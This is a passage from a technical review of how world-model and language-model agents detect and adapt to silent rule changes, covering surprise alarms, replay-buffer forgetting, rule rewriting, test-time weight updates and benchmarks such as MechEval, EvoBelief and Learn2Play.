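The surprise alarm detected changes that were obvious on screen almost at once, but it was slow to detect some changes in physics. On the quadruped, surprise scores under stronger damping were hardly distinguishable from those under normal conditions. Yang similarly found one-step surprise too weak and noisy to be a reliable alarm for DreamerV3.

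Fast detection is of little use if the detector often raises false alarms. RIQN took 1.7 steps on average to detect stronger damping in the pole task, but its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%. In the four Atari games, the rate was 17–43%. The surprise alarm's false-positive rate was 1% or less in every environment. Even a 1% rate could be too high for an agent that retrains after every alarm, because a 1% chance at each step would mean a false alarm about every 100 steps.

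RIQN's results also suggest a drawback to testing each variable separately. Separate tests stop averaging from hiding a change in one variable, but every extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

### Unfamiliar views and faulty sensors

High surprise can come from unfamiliar views as well as from changed rules. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a grid world where the agent had always gone through a door from left to right. The detector often reacted to the view back through the door, which the agent had rarely or never seen, instead of the disabled goal. Its accuracy was 49%, compared with 91% when the agent had trained from both sides of the door. Broader exploration during training can therefore reduce false alarms.

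Noise causes a similar confusion. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues found that DreamerV3's surprise rose as they added noise to the cameras and other sensors of simulated vehicles and robots. To make the agent more robust, they had it respond to apparent sensor faults by using the combination of sensors that produced the least surprise. This helped it keep driving when up to five sensors failed, as long as at least one still worked.

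After a rule change, the same method could do harm. If one camera shows the car sliding on a newly icy road and another shows little of the road, the old model will predict the second camera's images better, so the agent might ignore the camera that shows the change. The experiments tested only faulty sensors, so this risk is an inference from how the method works.

A version for agents with one sensor may be less prone to this error. It rejects an image if the model's reconstruction error, without using memory, is at least five standard deviations above average. The agent then acts on its predicted state until a usable image arrives. Images of a slippery road that looks normal would probably pass this check, because each image is judged separately from the movement before it. But a change that makes the scene look strange could still lead the agent to reject accurate images.

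An agent can tell a brief disturbance from a lasting change by waiting to see whether its model's errors continue. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, contrast a bump to a robot's arm with a heavy object the robot has picked up. Both cause errors at first, but only the object's weight continues to affect the arm. A model that adapts quickly will overreact to the bump, while one that adapts slowly will keep using the wrong weight. ε-WM therefore makes two corrections. The fast one loses half its strength in about three steps, and the slow one builds up only if the errors continue. Waiting won't help the agent distinguish a permanently damaged sensor from a permanent rule change, though, because both keep causing errors.

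### Changes the agent never observes

All these detection methods depend on the agent encountering the change. Suppose an agent carries parcels past a lake. It can cross by a bridge, and it has learned that stepping onto the water is dangerous. If somebody closes the bridge with a gate, the model still predicts that the agent's next step will put it on the bridge. The gate stops the agent, so the prediction fails on the first attempt and every later one.

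Now suppose the bridge stays open but the lake freezes, so that walking straight across becomes safe and much quicker. The agent still takes the bridge, where its predictions remain correct. Because the old and new rules predict the same outcomes for everything the agent does, D is 0 in the delay formula h/D, and the expected delay is infinite. Lowering the alarm's threshold would only cause false alarms. DreamerV2 had the same problem when lava became safe.

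Delay scores can leave out failures in which the agent never observes the change. Zollicoffer and colleagues count the delay from the first step at which a change is observable, which is reasonable for comparing detectors, but an agent that never looks at the frozen lake would have no delay to count.

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes an early experiment with three agents in small mazes. Each agent learned a model of the maze and used it to practise between real moves. In the first test, the short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Two agents reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps. The third received almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps, so running into a closed path repeatedly doesn't guarantee that an agent will find another.

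In the second test, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old path stayed open. The only agent that found the shortcut added a bonus of c√n to the value of each action, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and c sets the strength of the bonus. If c is 0.01, an action untried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 1, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. The bonus also counted during imagined practice, so the agent could plan a long route to a place it hadn't checked recently.

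### What it costs to keep checking

Before the shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus earned slightly less than it could have, because it kept trying inferior actions. Sutton notes that in a maze that never changes, it would eventually fall behind an otherwise identical agent without the bonus.

The lake example shows how large this loss might be. Suppose the lake freezes 10 times in 10,000 trips, at times the agent can't predict. Walking across the ice saves 2 points per trip, and stepping into unfrozen water loses 20. If the agent tests the water every 100 trips, it loses about 2,000 points to testing. It also discovers each freeze an average of 50 trips late, so it misses another 1,000 points in savings. This ignores the tests it can skip while the lake is frozen. Testing every 10 trips reduces the missed savings to 100 points but raises the loss from testing to 20,000. The best interval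 is about 141 trips, for a total loss of about 2,830 points. If the lake froze four times as often, the agent should test twice as often, and the total loss would double.

The same square-root pattern appears in theory. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it has to learn by trying them. *On Limited-Memory Subsampling Strategies for Bandits* (2021) cites a lower bound for T choices and Γ sudden changes in the rewards. For every strategy, some sequence of changes makes its total reward fall short of always choosing the best option by at least on the order of √(TΓ). *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) explains that this happens because a strategy that explores less may keep making a bad choice for longer after a change.

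These calculations assume that the agent survives its mistakes and can keep testing, but a robot that falls through thin ice may not be able to. Domberg and Schildbach point out that a reinforcement learning agent usually has to repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, which is often unacceptable on real machines. Looking at the ice from the shore would be safer than stepping on it, but only some changes are visible from a distance.

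It is also hard to know how much exploration is enough. Sutton suggests that an agent could learn to adjust its exploration bonus to how often the environment changes. But the agent can only count the changes it notices, so if it explores too little, it may miss most of them and conclude that it needs to explore even less.

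## How an out-of-date model is corrected

An agent that has detected a rule change still has to decide which knowledge to discard, and it may need that knowledge again if the old rules return. Correcting the model also achieves little if the agent keeps following a policy it learned under the old rules.

### Discarding old data only where new data arrives

In the LoCA test, the rewards change so that the better of two exits becomes the worse one. DreamerV2 failed this test when it kept its full replay buffer, because the buffer still held outdated rewards. It also failed with a cleared buffer, because it forgot the rest of the environment. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues avoid both problems with a buffer that deletes an old experience only when a new one arrives from a nearby state.

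The agent first needs a measure of distance. At the start of training it acts at random, and a network learns to turn each state into a list of numbers, so that states one action apart get similar numbers and other states get different ones. The agent then handles each new experience as follows:

1. It finds all stored experiences that began within a set distance of the new one.
2. If there are already N of them, it deletes the oldest.
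3. It stores the new experience.

Suppose N is 3, and the buffer holds three experiences of exit 1 with a reward of 4 and three of exit 2 with a reward of 2. The reward at exit 1 then drops to 1. After three more visits to exit 1, three experiences with the new reward have replaced the old ones, and the three from exit 2 remain. An ordinary buffer with room for six deletes its oldest experiences wherever they came from, so six visits to exit 1 would remove all its data on exit 2.

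On the simulated arm with two targets, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at target 1 after the actual reward had fallen from 4 to 1. A small buffer corrected that prediction but made the model forget the reward at target 2. With local forgetting, DreamerV2 predicted about 1 at target 1 and stayed accurate elsewhere. Local forgetting also changed the plan, and over ten runs both DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to the best possible return from starting points across the whole environment.

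The buffer can also be much smaller. In an 8×8 grid world, a simpler agent adapted with about 25,600 stored experiences, while the best ordinary buffer held 1.8 million and still failed. The two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return for a while after the change, then got worse as experience from the changed corner displaced the rest.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in rewards. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so the researchers kept the old sequences and erased only the outdated rewards from them. If the transitions changed, the sequences themselves would be wrong. A new wall could also lengthen the path between two neighbouring squares, and the agent would have to relearn its measure of distance.

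If the reward at exit 1 went back to 4, the agent would need to collect it again, but it should lose nothing elsewhere. Local forgetting doesn't help with changes the agent never observes, because old data from places it no longer visits stays in the buffer indefinitely.

### Clearing the buffer or restarting the model

Some changes, such as a doubling of gravity, affect the whole environment and make nearly every movement a robot has recorded out of date. Yang compared three responses to such changes, all starting from the same trained DreamerV3 agent. The first continued training with the full buffer, the second kept only the newest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored steps, and the third reset the parts of the model that make predictions to random weights. The table shows average returns over three runs.

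| Change | Frames after the change | Continued training | Discarded old data | Restarted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motors at half strength | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motors at half strength | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

After gravity doubled, the agent that restarted its model at first did worse than the agent that made no special adjustment, because the new model had to relearn everything. It later almost caught up with the agent that had discarded data, and the remaining difference is within the variation between runs. All three agents kept their old policy and went on training it inside the model, so these returns reflect corrections to the policy as well as to the model.

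Yang does not make clear whether the restarted agent also lost its old data. If it kept the data and still recovered, the old weights must have been a large part of the problem.

Yang triggered these responses at the exact moment of the change. When the agent's own alarm triggered the deletion instead, after gravity doubled, the later advantage over continued training was about the same, at 203 points.

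Discarding data hurt performance after a milder change. When gravity increased by 50%, the agent that discarded most of its data levelled off at a return of about 716, compared with about 900 for the agent that kept all of it.

Domberg and Schildbach retrain DreamerV3 only on experience from after the alarm. A simulated walking figure with a weakened joint was back on its feet within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally. A four-legged robot regained a steady gait after about 5,000 steps on average, but one run never stabilised. A model car needed about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, to drive steadily after moving from simulation to a real track, and about 40,000 steps to earn as much reward as in simulation.

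Domberg and Schildbach don't try to preserve old skills, because they assume any old knowledge may become false. They didn't compare their agents with ones that kept the old data, so the recovery times don't show how much deleting it helped.

### When the old rules return

Whether to keep old data depends on how wrong it is and how much new data the agent has. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple estimate. Suppose an agent wants to know how strongly a motor now responds. It has nₒ old measurements and n_f fresh ones, all with noise variance σ², and the change has shifted the true value by M. To make the expected squared error as small as possible, it should give the average of the old measurements a weight of

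β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/nₒ + σ²/n_f).

With 10,000 old measurements, 100 new ones and σ = 1, the old data should get about 99% of the weight if the value hasn't changed, 50% if it has shifted by 0.1, and 1% if it has shifted by 1.

DreamerV3 had a similar turning point in the walking task. When the motors permanently dropped to 60% of their strength, training only on the newest 10,000 steps lowered the agent's return by 154 compared with training on everything. At 50% strength, it raised the return by 68.

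The researchers also alternated between normal and half-strength motors every 20,000 frames. The table shows average returns over five runs. The last column shows results for a buffer that keeps a broader mix of past experience.

| Change | All data | Newest 10,000 steps | Broader mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
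| Motors alternate between normal and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

When the old rules kept returning, discarding old data lowered the return by 191 points. Clearing the buffer once had worked best after a permanent change, but when the rules alternated, it gave a return of 312 in a separate set of runs, compared with 487 for keeping everything. The broader mix looks like a good compromise for an agent that can't tell which kind of change it faces, though it lowered the return by 120 points when nothing changed.

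Age helps identify out-of-date data only if the old rules do not return. Yang and colleagues measure how well age works by the chance that a random outdated experience is older than a random current one. This chance was 100% after the permanent changes and averaged 54% under the alternating conditions, close to the 50% expected if age were uninformative.

They also tried to automate the decision by using the motors' responses to estimate how large the change was and how well the age of data indicated whether it was outdated. This method chose the better of the first two strategies in 19 of 24 recorded training histories. In the five runs where the motors permanently dropped to half strength, it always detected the change one episode later but chose correctly in only three. It also used the complete history, including later data that an agent in the middle of a task would not have.

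Discarding data under alternating conditions also hurt performance with a different simulated body and with TD-MPC2. After permanent damage, discarding data helped less consistently, adding 184 points for DreamerV3 on the other body but only 8 for TD-MPC2, which was within the noise.

### Replaying surprising experience more often

An agent can also keep all its data and change how often it trains on each part. Yang and colleagues tried to suppress outdated data by giving less weight to experiences that the current model predicted badly. After the motors weakened, this agent's return was 163, no better than the 177 of an agent that sampled all its data equally. Just after a change, the model still fits the old data best, so the weighting probably favoured the outdated data.

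Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, do the reverse. Their agent samples each experience in proportion to

p = cβᵛ + (L + ε)ᵅ,

where v is the number of times the agent has already trained on the experience, L is the size of the model's loss on it, and ε is a small constant. With their settings, c = 10,000 and α = β = 0.7, the first term starts at 10,000 and falls to about 280 when v reaches 10 and 8 when it reaches 20. A loss of 100 contributes about 25. New experiences therefore come first, and the model's errors matter more once the agent has replayed an experience many times.

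In one test, DreamerV2 controlled simulated bodies, and the researchers restricted the bodies' movements for the first 500,000 steps. After another 250,000 steps without the restrictions, DreamerV2's average return across three tasks was 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it.

In another test, a ball appeared in an empty arena. The agent had no task and got a reward only for exploring what its model was unsure about. With ordinary replay, it took ten times as long to start interacting with the ball as an agent that had the ball from the beginning. Curious Replay cut that time by a factor of more than six. Because the policy trains on the same batches as the model, Curious Replay also gives it more imagined practice in new situations.

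Curious Replay keeps the old data, so an agent using it should lose little performance when old conditions return. When the researchers changed the background image in several control tasks and later restored it, the agent did as well as one with ordinary replay, though this test changed only the environment's appearance, not its rules. In the arena, the model showed no sign of forgetting the ball after the researchers removed it, whereas clearing the buffer made its predictions about the ball much worse. When the environment didn't change, DreamerV3 did almost as well with Curious Replay as with ordinary replay, averaging 735 compared with 740 across 20 standard tasks.

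Kauvar and colleagues did not design the method for changed rewards, and it might struggle with them because of its formula. Once the model has learned that exit 1 gives a reward of 1, it has a high loss on old experiences in which exit 1 gave 4, so the agent would replay those more often. Changed transitions could cause the same conflict, but the agents still adapted when the researchers removed the restrictions on their movement.

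### Rewriting explicit rules

If the model consists of explicit rules, an agent can replace one rule and leave the others alone. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes such an agent for Monopoly, which people often play with their own house rules. The agent stores the game as linked facts, such as the $80 price of Baltic Avenue. Each rule lists the facts that must hold, an action, and the fact the action changes. When the rules predict the next state badly, the agent searches for a better set by adding a condition to a rule, removing one, or adding a new rule.

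An outside team created altered versions of the game without telling the researchers what had changed. The agent detected 73.8% of the changes and raised no false alarms. Some of the changes it missed may have been harmless, since the agent's win rate did not always drop.

The researchers then raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut some rents to zero. The agent's win rate against a hand-written opponent fell from about 48% to 25%. With retraining, it recovered to about 50%, faster than a standard agent's did.

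However, the agent in this test retrained in the real game instead of using the rewritten rules to repair its plan. Its only advantage was that its network received the stored facts as an extra input. Peng and colleagues tested the learned rules separately and found that they predicted the next state much better than chance but never perfectly. The researchers had not yet trained the agent on games simulated with those rules, and they leave open whether the agent could return to the original game without retraining.

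In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on experience simulated with explicit rules. Each rule in their system, WorldCloner, has a range of states in which it applies, an action and an effect. Suppose the agent moves forward from column 1 and arrives in column 2. WorldCloner creates a rule that "forward" adds 1 to the column number in column 1. When moving forward later has the same effect in column 6, WorldCloner extends the rule to columns 1–6, including four columns where the agent has never tried moving forward. If a wall then stops the agent in column 4, WorldCloner splits the rule into one for columns 1–3 and one for columns 5–6, and adds a rule that "forward" does nothing in column 4.

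After a rule change, the agent corrects its model in the same way. If the yellow key no longer opens a door, the failed attempt contradicts a rule that covers only that situation. Splitting the rule would leave nothing, so the agent deletes it. The alarm goes off after the same rule fails twice in a row, and each correction after that needs only one observation.

The agent then trains its neural policy on 60% real experience and 40% experience simulated with the corrected rules. Balloch and colleagues compared the agent with DreamerV2 and with PPO, which has no world model, in small grid worlds. The table shows the average number of real steps each agent took after a change to reach 95% of its final performance.

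| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmful lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes harmful | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner corrected individual rules almost immediately, but its policy took up to about a million steps to recover. One reason is that deleting the rule for the yellow key doesn't add one for the blue key. The agent has to discover by exploring that the blue key works, and its policy then has to learn a new route from many examples.

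When the lava became harmless, the agent needed about 55,000 simulated steps in addition to the 83,000 real ones, for a total of 138,000. PPO needed 139,000 real steps. The rules therefore replaced some real experience with simulated experience, but the policy still needed about the same total. Raising the simulated share above 40% kept the agent from recovering fully.

DreamerV2 needed fewer real steps than WorldCloner to switch keys, but over 200 times as many policy updates. PPO and WorldCloner both took more than 25,000 steps to react to the harmless lava, and they found the shortcut across it through small random variations in their behaviour.

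If the yellow key started working again, one successful attempt would restore the rule. But the agent would first have to try that key, and its policy might need another long period of training. Balloch and colleagues did not test this. They also gave WorldCloner a ready-made description of the objects, colours and positions in the grid, and assumed that the agent's goal would stay the same.

### Inferring the current rules from recent experience

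Some networks can adapt without changing their weights. A context-aware model has an extra input, c, that summarises the agent's recent transitions, and it predicts the next state from s, a and c. If a robot's last few pushes moved a block farther than usual, c changes and the model predicts longer slides. Yang and colleagues also mention a method that uses recent experience to adapt a walking robot's policy directly.

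Meta-learning trains a model on many variations of an environment so that it can adapt from a small amount of recent data. Yang and colleagues cite one such model that can adjust to changes in a robot's body, terrain or load.

A model that uses context inference should readjust quickly when the old rules return, because recent transitions will soon look like the old ones. This works only if the network learned during training which evidence to use. Khan and Šiljak's model, for example, had not learned to use motion as a sign of a slippery floor.

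An agent can also keep a separate model for each set of rules. Domberg and Schildbach describe an early method that stores a predictor and a policy for each environment, and trains a new pair from scratch when none of the existing predictors is accurate enough. If old rules return, the agent can reuse the stored predictor and policy. But in a new environment it has to learn everything again, even if only one rule is different.

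Adding a correction to the old model avoids that problem. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) describes ReDRAW, a method that freezes a trained world model and learns a correction to its predictions from a small dataset collected under the new conditions. If the old rules returned, the agent could presumably switch the correction off. But ReDRAW learns the correction before the agent acts, so it can't respond to a change partway through a task.

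### Updating the network while it plans

Several methods from 2026 update the world model's weights during use. The model is a JEPA, which compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list without reconstructing the image. Agents that use these methods search for a good sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then search again, so any correction to the model can affect the next action. They have no stored policy that could go out of date.

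*AdaJEPA* (2026) makes one small weight update after each observed transition. It restores the original weights at the end of every episode, so the agent doesn't have to relearn the old rules if they return, but it has to relearn any lasting change in every episode.

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) keep the updates from one episode to the next. They tested two changes, such as delayed motors or altered contact between objects, in each of four simulated tasks. After 500 episodes, the model's prediction error had fallen by an average of 83%. The planning score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.571 over the 500 episodes, compared with 0.267 for a model without updates. In some cases the old model ranked a worse plan above a better one, and the updated model reversed the order.

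The updates change only how the model predicts movement. The part that scores predicted states stays frozen, so the method could not correct its plans after a change of goal, such as the switch to misère tic-tac-toe. Zhang and colleagues also kept the new rules fixed throughout the test. Their agent never discards data from its buffer, so if the old rules returned, outdated experience would interfere as it does with Dreamer.

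Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, point out that updates based on prediction error alone may not repair the plan, because the agent learns only from the actions it takes and can still be wrong about the ones that would reach the goal. Their method, OpTTA, therefore minimises

prediction error + α × predicted distance from the goal,

where the second term is an average over the plans under consideration and α sets its weight. This term makes the model optimistic about those plans. If the agent tries one and it fails, the prediction error corrects the model.

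This deliberately encourages the overestimates that uncertainty penalties are meant to prevent, so it makes sense only if failed attempts have minor consequences. It might help an agent discover a shortcut that an overly pessimistic model would rule out, but Mete and colleagues did not test that.

When only the model's predictor was updated, OpTTA raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over a frozen model, compared with 6.9 points for updates based on prediction error alone. But most of the tests changed how the images looked, for example by blurring them, rather than changing the rules. In the maze tests with altered physics, the frozen model already succeeded 85.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Both kinds of update reduced success in a navigation task with distorted images. Like *AdaJEPA*, OpTTA restores the original weights after each task.

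### How many observations a new rule takes

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly networks learn individual rules in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Average prediction accuracy is a poor measure of this learning, because copying the last frame gets 98.8% of cells right.

Their measure, MechEval, covers 69 rules in 20 games, using 279 recordings of human play. The researchers used each game's program to determine when each rule takes effect and which cells it changes. The model predicts each frame before learning from it, and its score for a rule is the share of the changed cells that it predicts correctly. Plotting this score against the number of times the rule has already occurred gives a learning curve.

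They also built a network called WARC and trained it on recordings of other games. In a new game, it makes 20 small weight updates after every step. The table shows average accuracy over roughly the first 10 and the first 100 occurrences of each rule.

| Model | First 10 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | 53.1% | 73.8% |
| WARC without weight updates | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| WARC with a memory instead of updates | 21.5% | 23.8% |
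| WARC without earlier training | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| DreamerV3 with weight updates | 22.2% | 27.1% |
| *AdaJEPA*, modified for these games | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model that reads the history | 31.1% | 46.7% |

Onoda and colleagues count a rule as learned once the model's running average accuracy on it stays at 70% or above. WARC learned only about one in five rules within ten occurrences, half within 36, and 62% within 100. People can learn to play unfamiliar video games within a few hundred actions.

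The version with a memory, which is the closest to context inference, did little better than the version that could not adapt. This may be because it trained on only 16 or 17 games. Onoda and colleagues leave open whether much broader training would let a network learn new rules without weight updates.

WARC learned some rules too narrowly. On moves it had already seen in the same place and direction, its accuracy averaged 96.2% over the first 100 occurrences. Accuracy fell to 90.4% for a known direction from a new position, and to 71.4% for a new direction. For clicks, it fell from 72.9% on repeats to 34.3% on new objects. WARC could also apply a rule too broadly. After learning how an object moves, it often predicted that the object would pass through the first wall in its way.

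WARC needed direct evidence for each rule. When the researchers left every step involving a particular rule out of the training data, WARC predicted that rule no better than it would have without any updates. Learning about everything else would presumably not correct an agent's outdated rule.

MechEval tests unfamiliar games whose rules stay fixed throughout, so the model never has to overcome an outdated rule it learned earlier in the same game. WARC also starts each recording from its original weights, so the tests don't measure how well an updated model would handle a return to the old rules.

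To see whether better predictions improve play, Onoda and colleagues added WARC to a simple program that explores each game by favoring actions with unfamiliar predicted outcomes. On its own, the explorer scored 0.17 on the benchmark's efficiency scale of 0 to 100 and cleared the first level in 30% of runs. With a frozen WARC, the figures were 0.21 and 32%, and with an updating one they were 0.52 and 46%. With a perfect model that always returned the true next frame, they were 1.44 and 61%. Even with the perfect model, the explorer cleared no level in four of the 20 games, because it could predict the result of every move but could not work out the goal.

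## How language-model agents infer rules and revise them

An agent built on a language model starts with far more knowledge than the game-playing networks in the previous sections. Its training text covered doors, keys, chess and office life, so it has expectations about a new game before making a move. It can also write down the rules it infers as text or code. Part of its world model can therefore be stored outside its weights, where the agent can edit it after a single failure.

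Ying and colleagues separate a model of one particular environment, such as a map of New York City, from abstract knowledge that carries over to other places, such as how objects move. The abstract knowledge makes some rules likely in advance, so a few observations can be enough to identify the right one. In an environment that breaks the usual pattern, the same knowledge slows learning. Suppose an agent assigns a 99% probability to a red key being the correct key for a red door, and a 10% probability to a correct key failing for some other reason. Each failure cuts the odds in favour of the red key by a factor of ten, from 99:1 to 9.9:1 and then to about 1:1. An agent that started with even odds would be 91% sure that the key was wrong after one failure.

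An agent can hold a false belief about a rule because of its training text, or because it confirmed the rule in the environment and the rule then changed. Games with unfamiliar but fixed rules test only for the first kind of false belief. To test for the second, researchers have to let the agent rely on a rule before they change it.

### World models written as code

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) builds a world model out of small programs called laws. Each law has a precondition that determines when it applies and an effect on a small part of the state. For example, a law might give the probabilities of a zombie's next move. Each law also has a weight. When a new observation arrives, the method adjusts only the weights of the laws that applied. The agent learned from a single episode in a survival game, with no reward or goal, and its model beat an earlier method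 on 16 of 23 scenarios.

The rules of that game stayed fixed. With this design, a rule change should require correcting only the laws that made wrong predictions. Othello-GPT's knowledge of flipping, by contrast, seems to be spread over many local rules.

Code also lets an agent check a proposed rule against everything it has recorded. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two systems that do something like this in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Tycho can have an executable model of a game written and tested, then plan with it. It scored 100% on the public games in July 2026, for $2,986. Retrodict logs every frame, and a proposed rule must reproduce the recorded history before the agent acts on it in the game.

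Checking a proposed rule against the full history works well while the rules stay the same. After a change, it could lead the agent to reject the correct new rule, because that rule contradicts the older records. The agent would have to propose both a new rule and when it took effect.

### How EvoBelief tests a rule before relying on it

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe an agent that treats every rule as provisional. The language model's weights never change. Outside them, the agent keeps a description of the current situation, which it clears after each episode, and a set of rules about the environment, which it keeps. Each rule has the form

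C ∧ A ⇒ Y,

where C is a condition, A is an action and Y is a result that the agent can observe. An example would be "if the door is locked and the agent is holding the blue key, toggling the door opens it".

The agent proposes a rule when an outcome contradicts the language model's prediction, or when the answer to an open question would change its next action. It can keep several explanations at once. In the researchers' example, a chemical decomposes at 100 °C although the language model predicted it would be stable up to 120 °C. The cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel, so the agent needs an experiment to distinguish them.

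A newly proposed rule does not influence the agent's plans until it has support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects. Support can come from ordinary play or from experiments, both of which draw on the same limited number of actions. Before an experiment, the agent specifies which results would count for and against the rule. If the rule's condition never held during the experiment, the result does not count either way.

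Once a rule qualifies, it can override the language model's prediction or supply a step in a plan. When the agent finds a counterexample, it narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the agent stops using the rule but keeps its record, and can restore the rule if later evidence supports it. The agent retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

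Ordinary code does all this counting. The language model that suggests actions never sees the rules. In the grid-world tests, code also proposes the rules and schedules the experiments. The results below are therefore stronger evidence about a system built around a language model than about the model's own ability to revise its beliefs.

### One door rule through a silent change

The grid world has two rooms, a locked door and three keys, and the agent has 24 steps to reach the far room and lift a box. The red key matches the door but never works. The blue key opens the door in episodes 1–20 and the green key in episodes 21–40, and the agent gets no notice of the switch. Two of the task's three versions add a rule that prior knowledge would not suggest. In one, the agent can lift the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In the other, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent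 must toggle the door again with empty hands to open it.

Wang and colleagues follow the door rule through one run of the version with the awkward box:

- **Episode 5.** An experiment confirms that toggling opens the door while the agent holds the blue key. The rule ignores whether the door is already open, so it soon fails, and the agent retires it within three decisions.
- **Episode 6.** A more careful rule replaces it, which requires the door to be locked and also depends on where the other keys lie. This rule guides every plan up to episode 20.
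- **Episodes 21 and 22.** The key has changed, and the rule fails at the first decision of both episodes. After failures in two separate episodes, the agent sets aside the evidence from before the switch.
- **Episode 24.** The agent starts to succeed again, using experiments and the language model's own suggestions.
- **Episode 26.** An experiment confirms the rule for the green key, which guides the remaining plans.

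The next table shows the percentage of episodes solved with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model. The frozen agent uses the same model but learns no rules. The first two rows combine results from the two versions that have an unexpected rule, on layouts the researchers had not used while building the system.

| Test | EvoBelief, before switch | EvoBelief, after | Frozen, before | Frozen, after |
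|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected rules | 63.3 | 75.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Unexpected rules, colours and rooms renamed | 74.2 | 87.5 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Key switch only | 83.3 | 78.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |

Over all 240 episodes in the first row, EvoBelief solved 69.6% and the frozen agent 1.3%. Most of that gap comes from the frozen agent's trouble with the unexpected rules, not from a difference in revision. The frozen agent carries nothing from one episode to the next, so it has no rule about the blue key to give up, and it failed just as badly before the switch. When the key switch was the only difficulty, it solved about 50% of the episodes in each half.

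Comparing EvoBelief's success rates before and after the switch gives better evidence. Its success rate recovered after the switch, and in the first two rows it ended up higher than before, presumably because the agent had already learned the rules that did not change. In the third row it fell by five points.

Without experiments, success on the development layouts fell from 79.2% to 0.4%, because the important rules never received enough independent support. Requiring independent support made little difference, however. A version that trusted a rule after its first success solved 68.3% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts. In this grid an action always has the same effect, so one success is good evidence. Where outcomes are partly random, a single failure might be bad luck, and Wang and colleagues say such settings would need statistical tests instead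 of simple counts.

EvoBelief would probably miss the same kind of change as the detection methods described earlier. If the green key had started to work while the blue one still did, nothing would have contradicted the blue-key rule.

### Learning rules that contradict prior knowledge

Prior knowledge can mislead an agent even when the rules never change. In a household text game, the frozen agent tried to cool a mug with a fridge across the kitchen. The game's output was that nothing happened, and the agent used up its 50 decisions without recovering. EvoBelief had already learned, from bread and lettuce, that it must stand at the open fridge, and it finished the task in ten decisions. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 76.1% of 134 household tasks and the frozen agent completed 44.8%.

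*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games designed so that agents can't rely on prior knowledge. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The agent gets a goal and a list of actions but no rules, and plays each game for five episodes, or ten for the five hardest games. In half the games, the characters or layout change between episodes, but the underlying rules stay the same. A score of 100 corresponds to the best known result or an estimate of it.

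The researchers compared eleven models in OpenCode, software that lets a model keep notes and run programs, and recruited 21–30 students per game. The table includes four of the models, plus Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, Claude Code. The last column compares early and late episodes.

| Player | Best episode | Average | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
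| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

In Li and colleagues' study, the average student's best episode scored lower than that of every model except GPT-5 Mini. The paper emphasises that the top students had higher peak scores than any agent, but it picked the best of 21–30 people separately for each game, whereas each agent's figure is an average over three attempts.

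An agent that stores rules as text can also write a rule that excludes a good strategy. In a game about combining gems, one method rewrote the agent's prompt after each episode. The agent had tried only one combination of mid-level gems, jade with opal, and it had failed. A later prompt included an instruction never to combine gems at that level or the next, even in pairs the agent had never tried. Its score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791. EvoBelief's requirement of independent support is meant to prevent this kind of overgeneralization.

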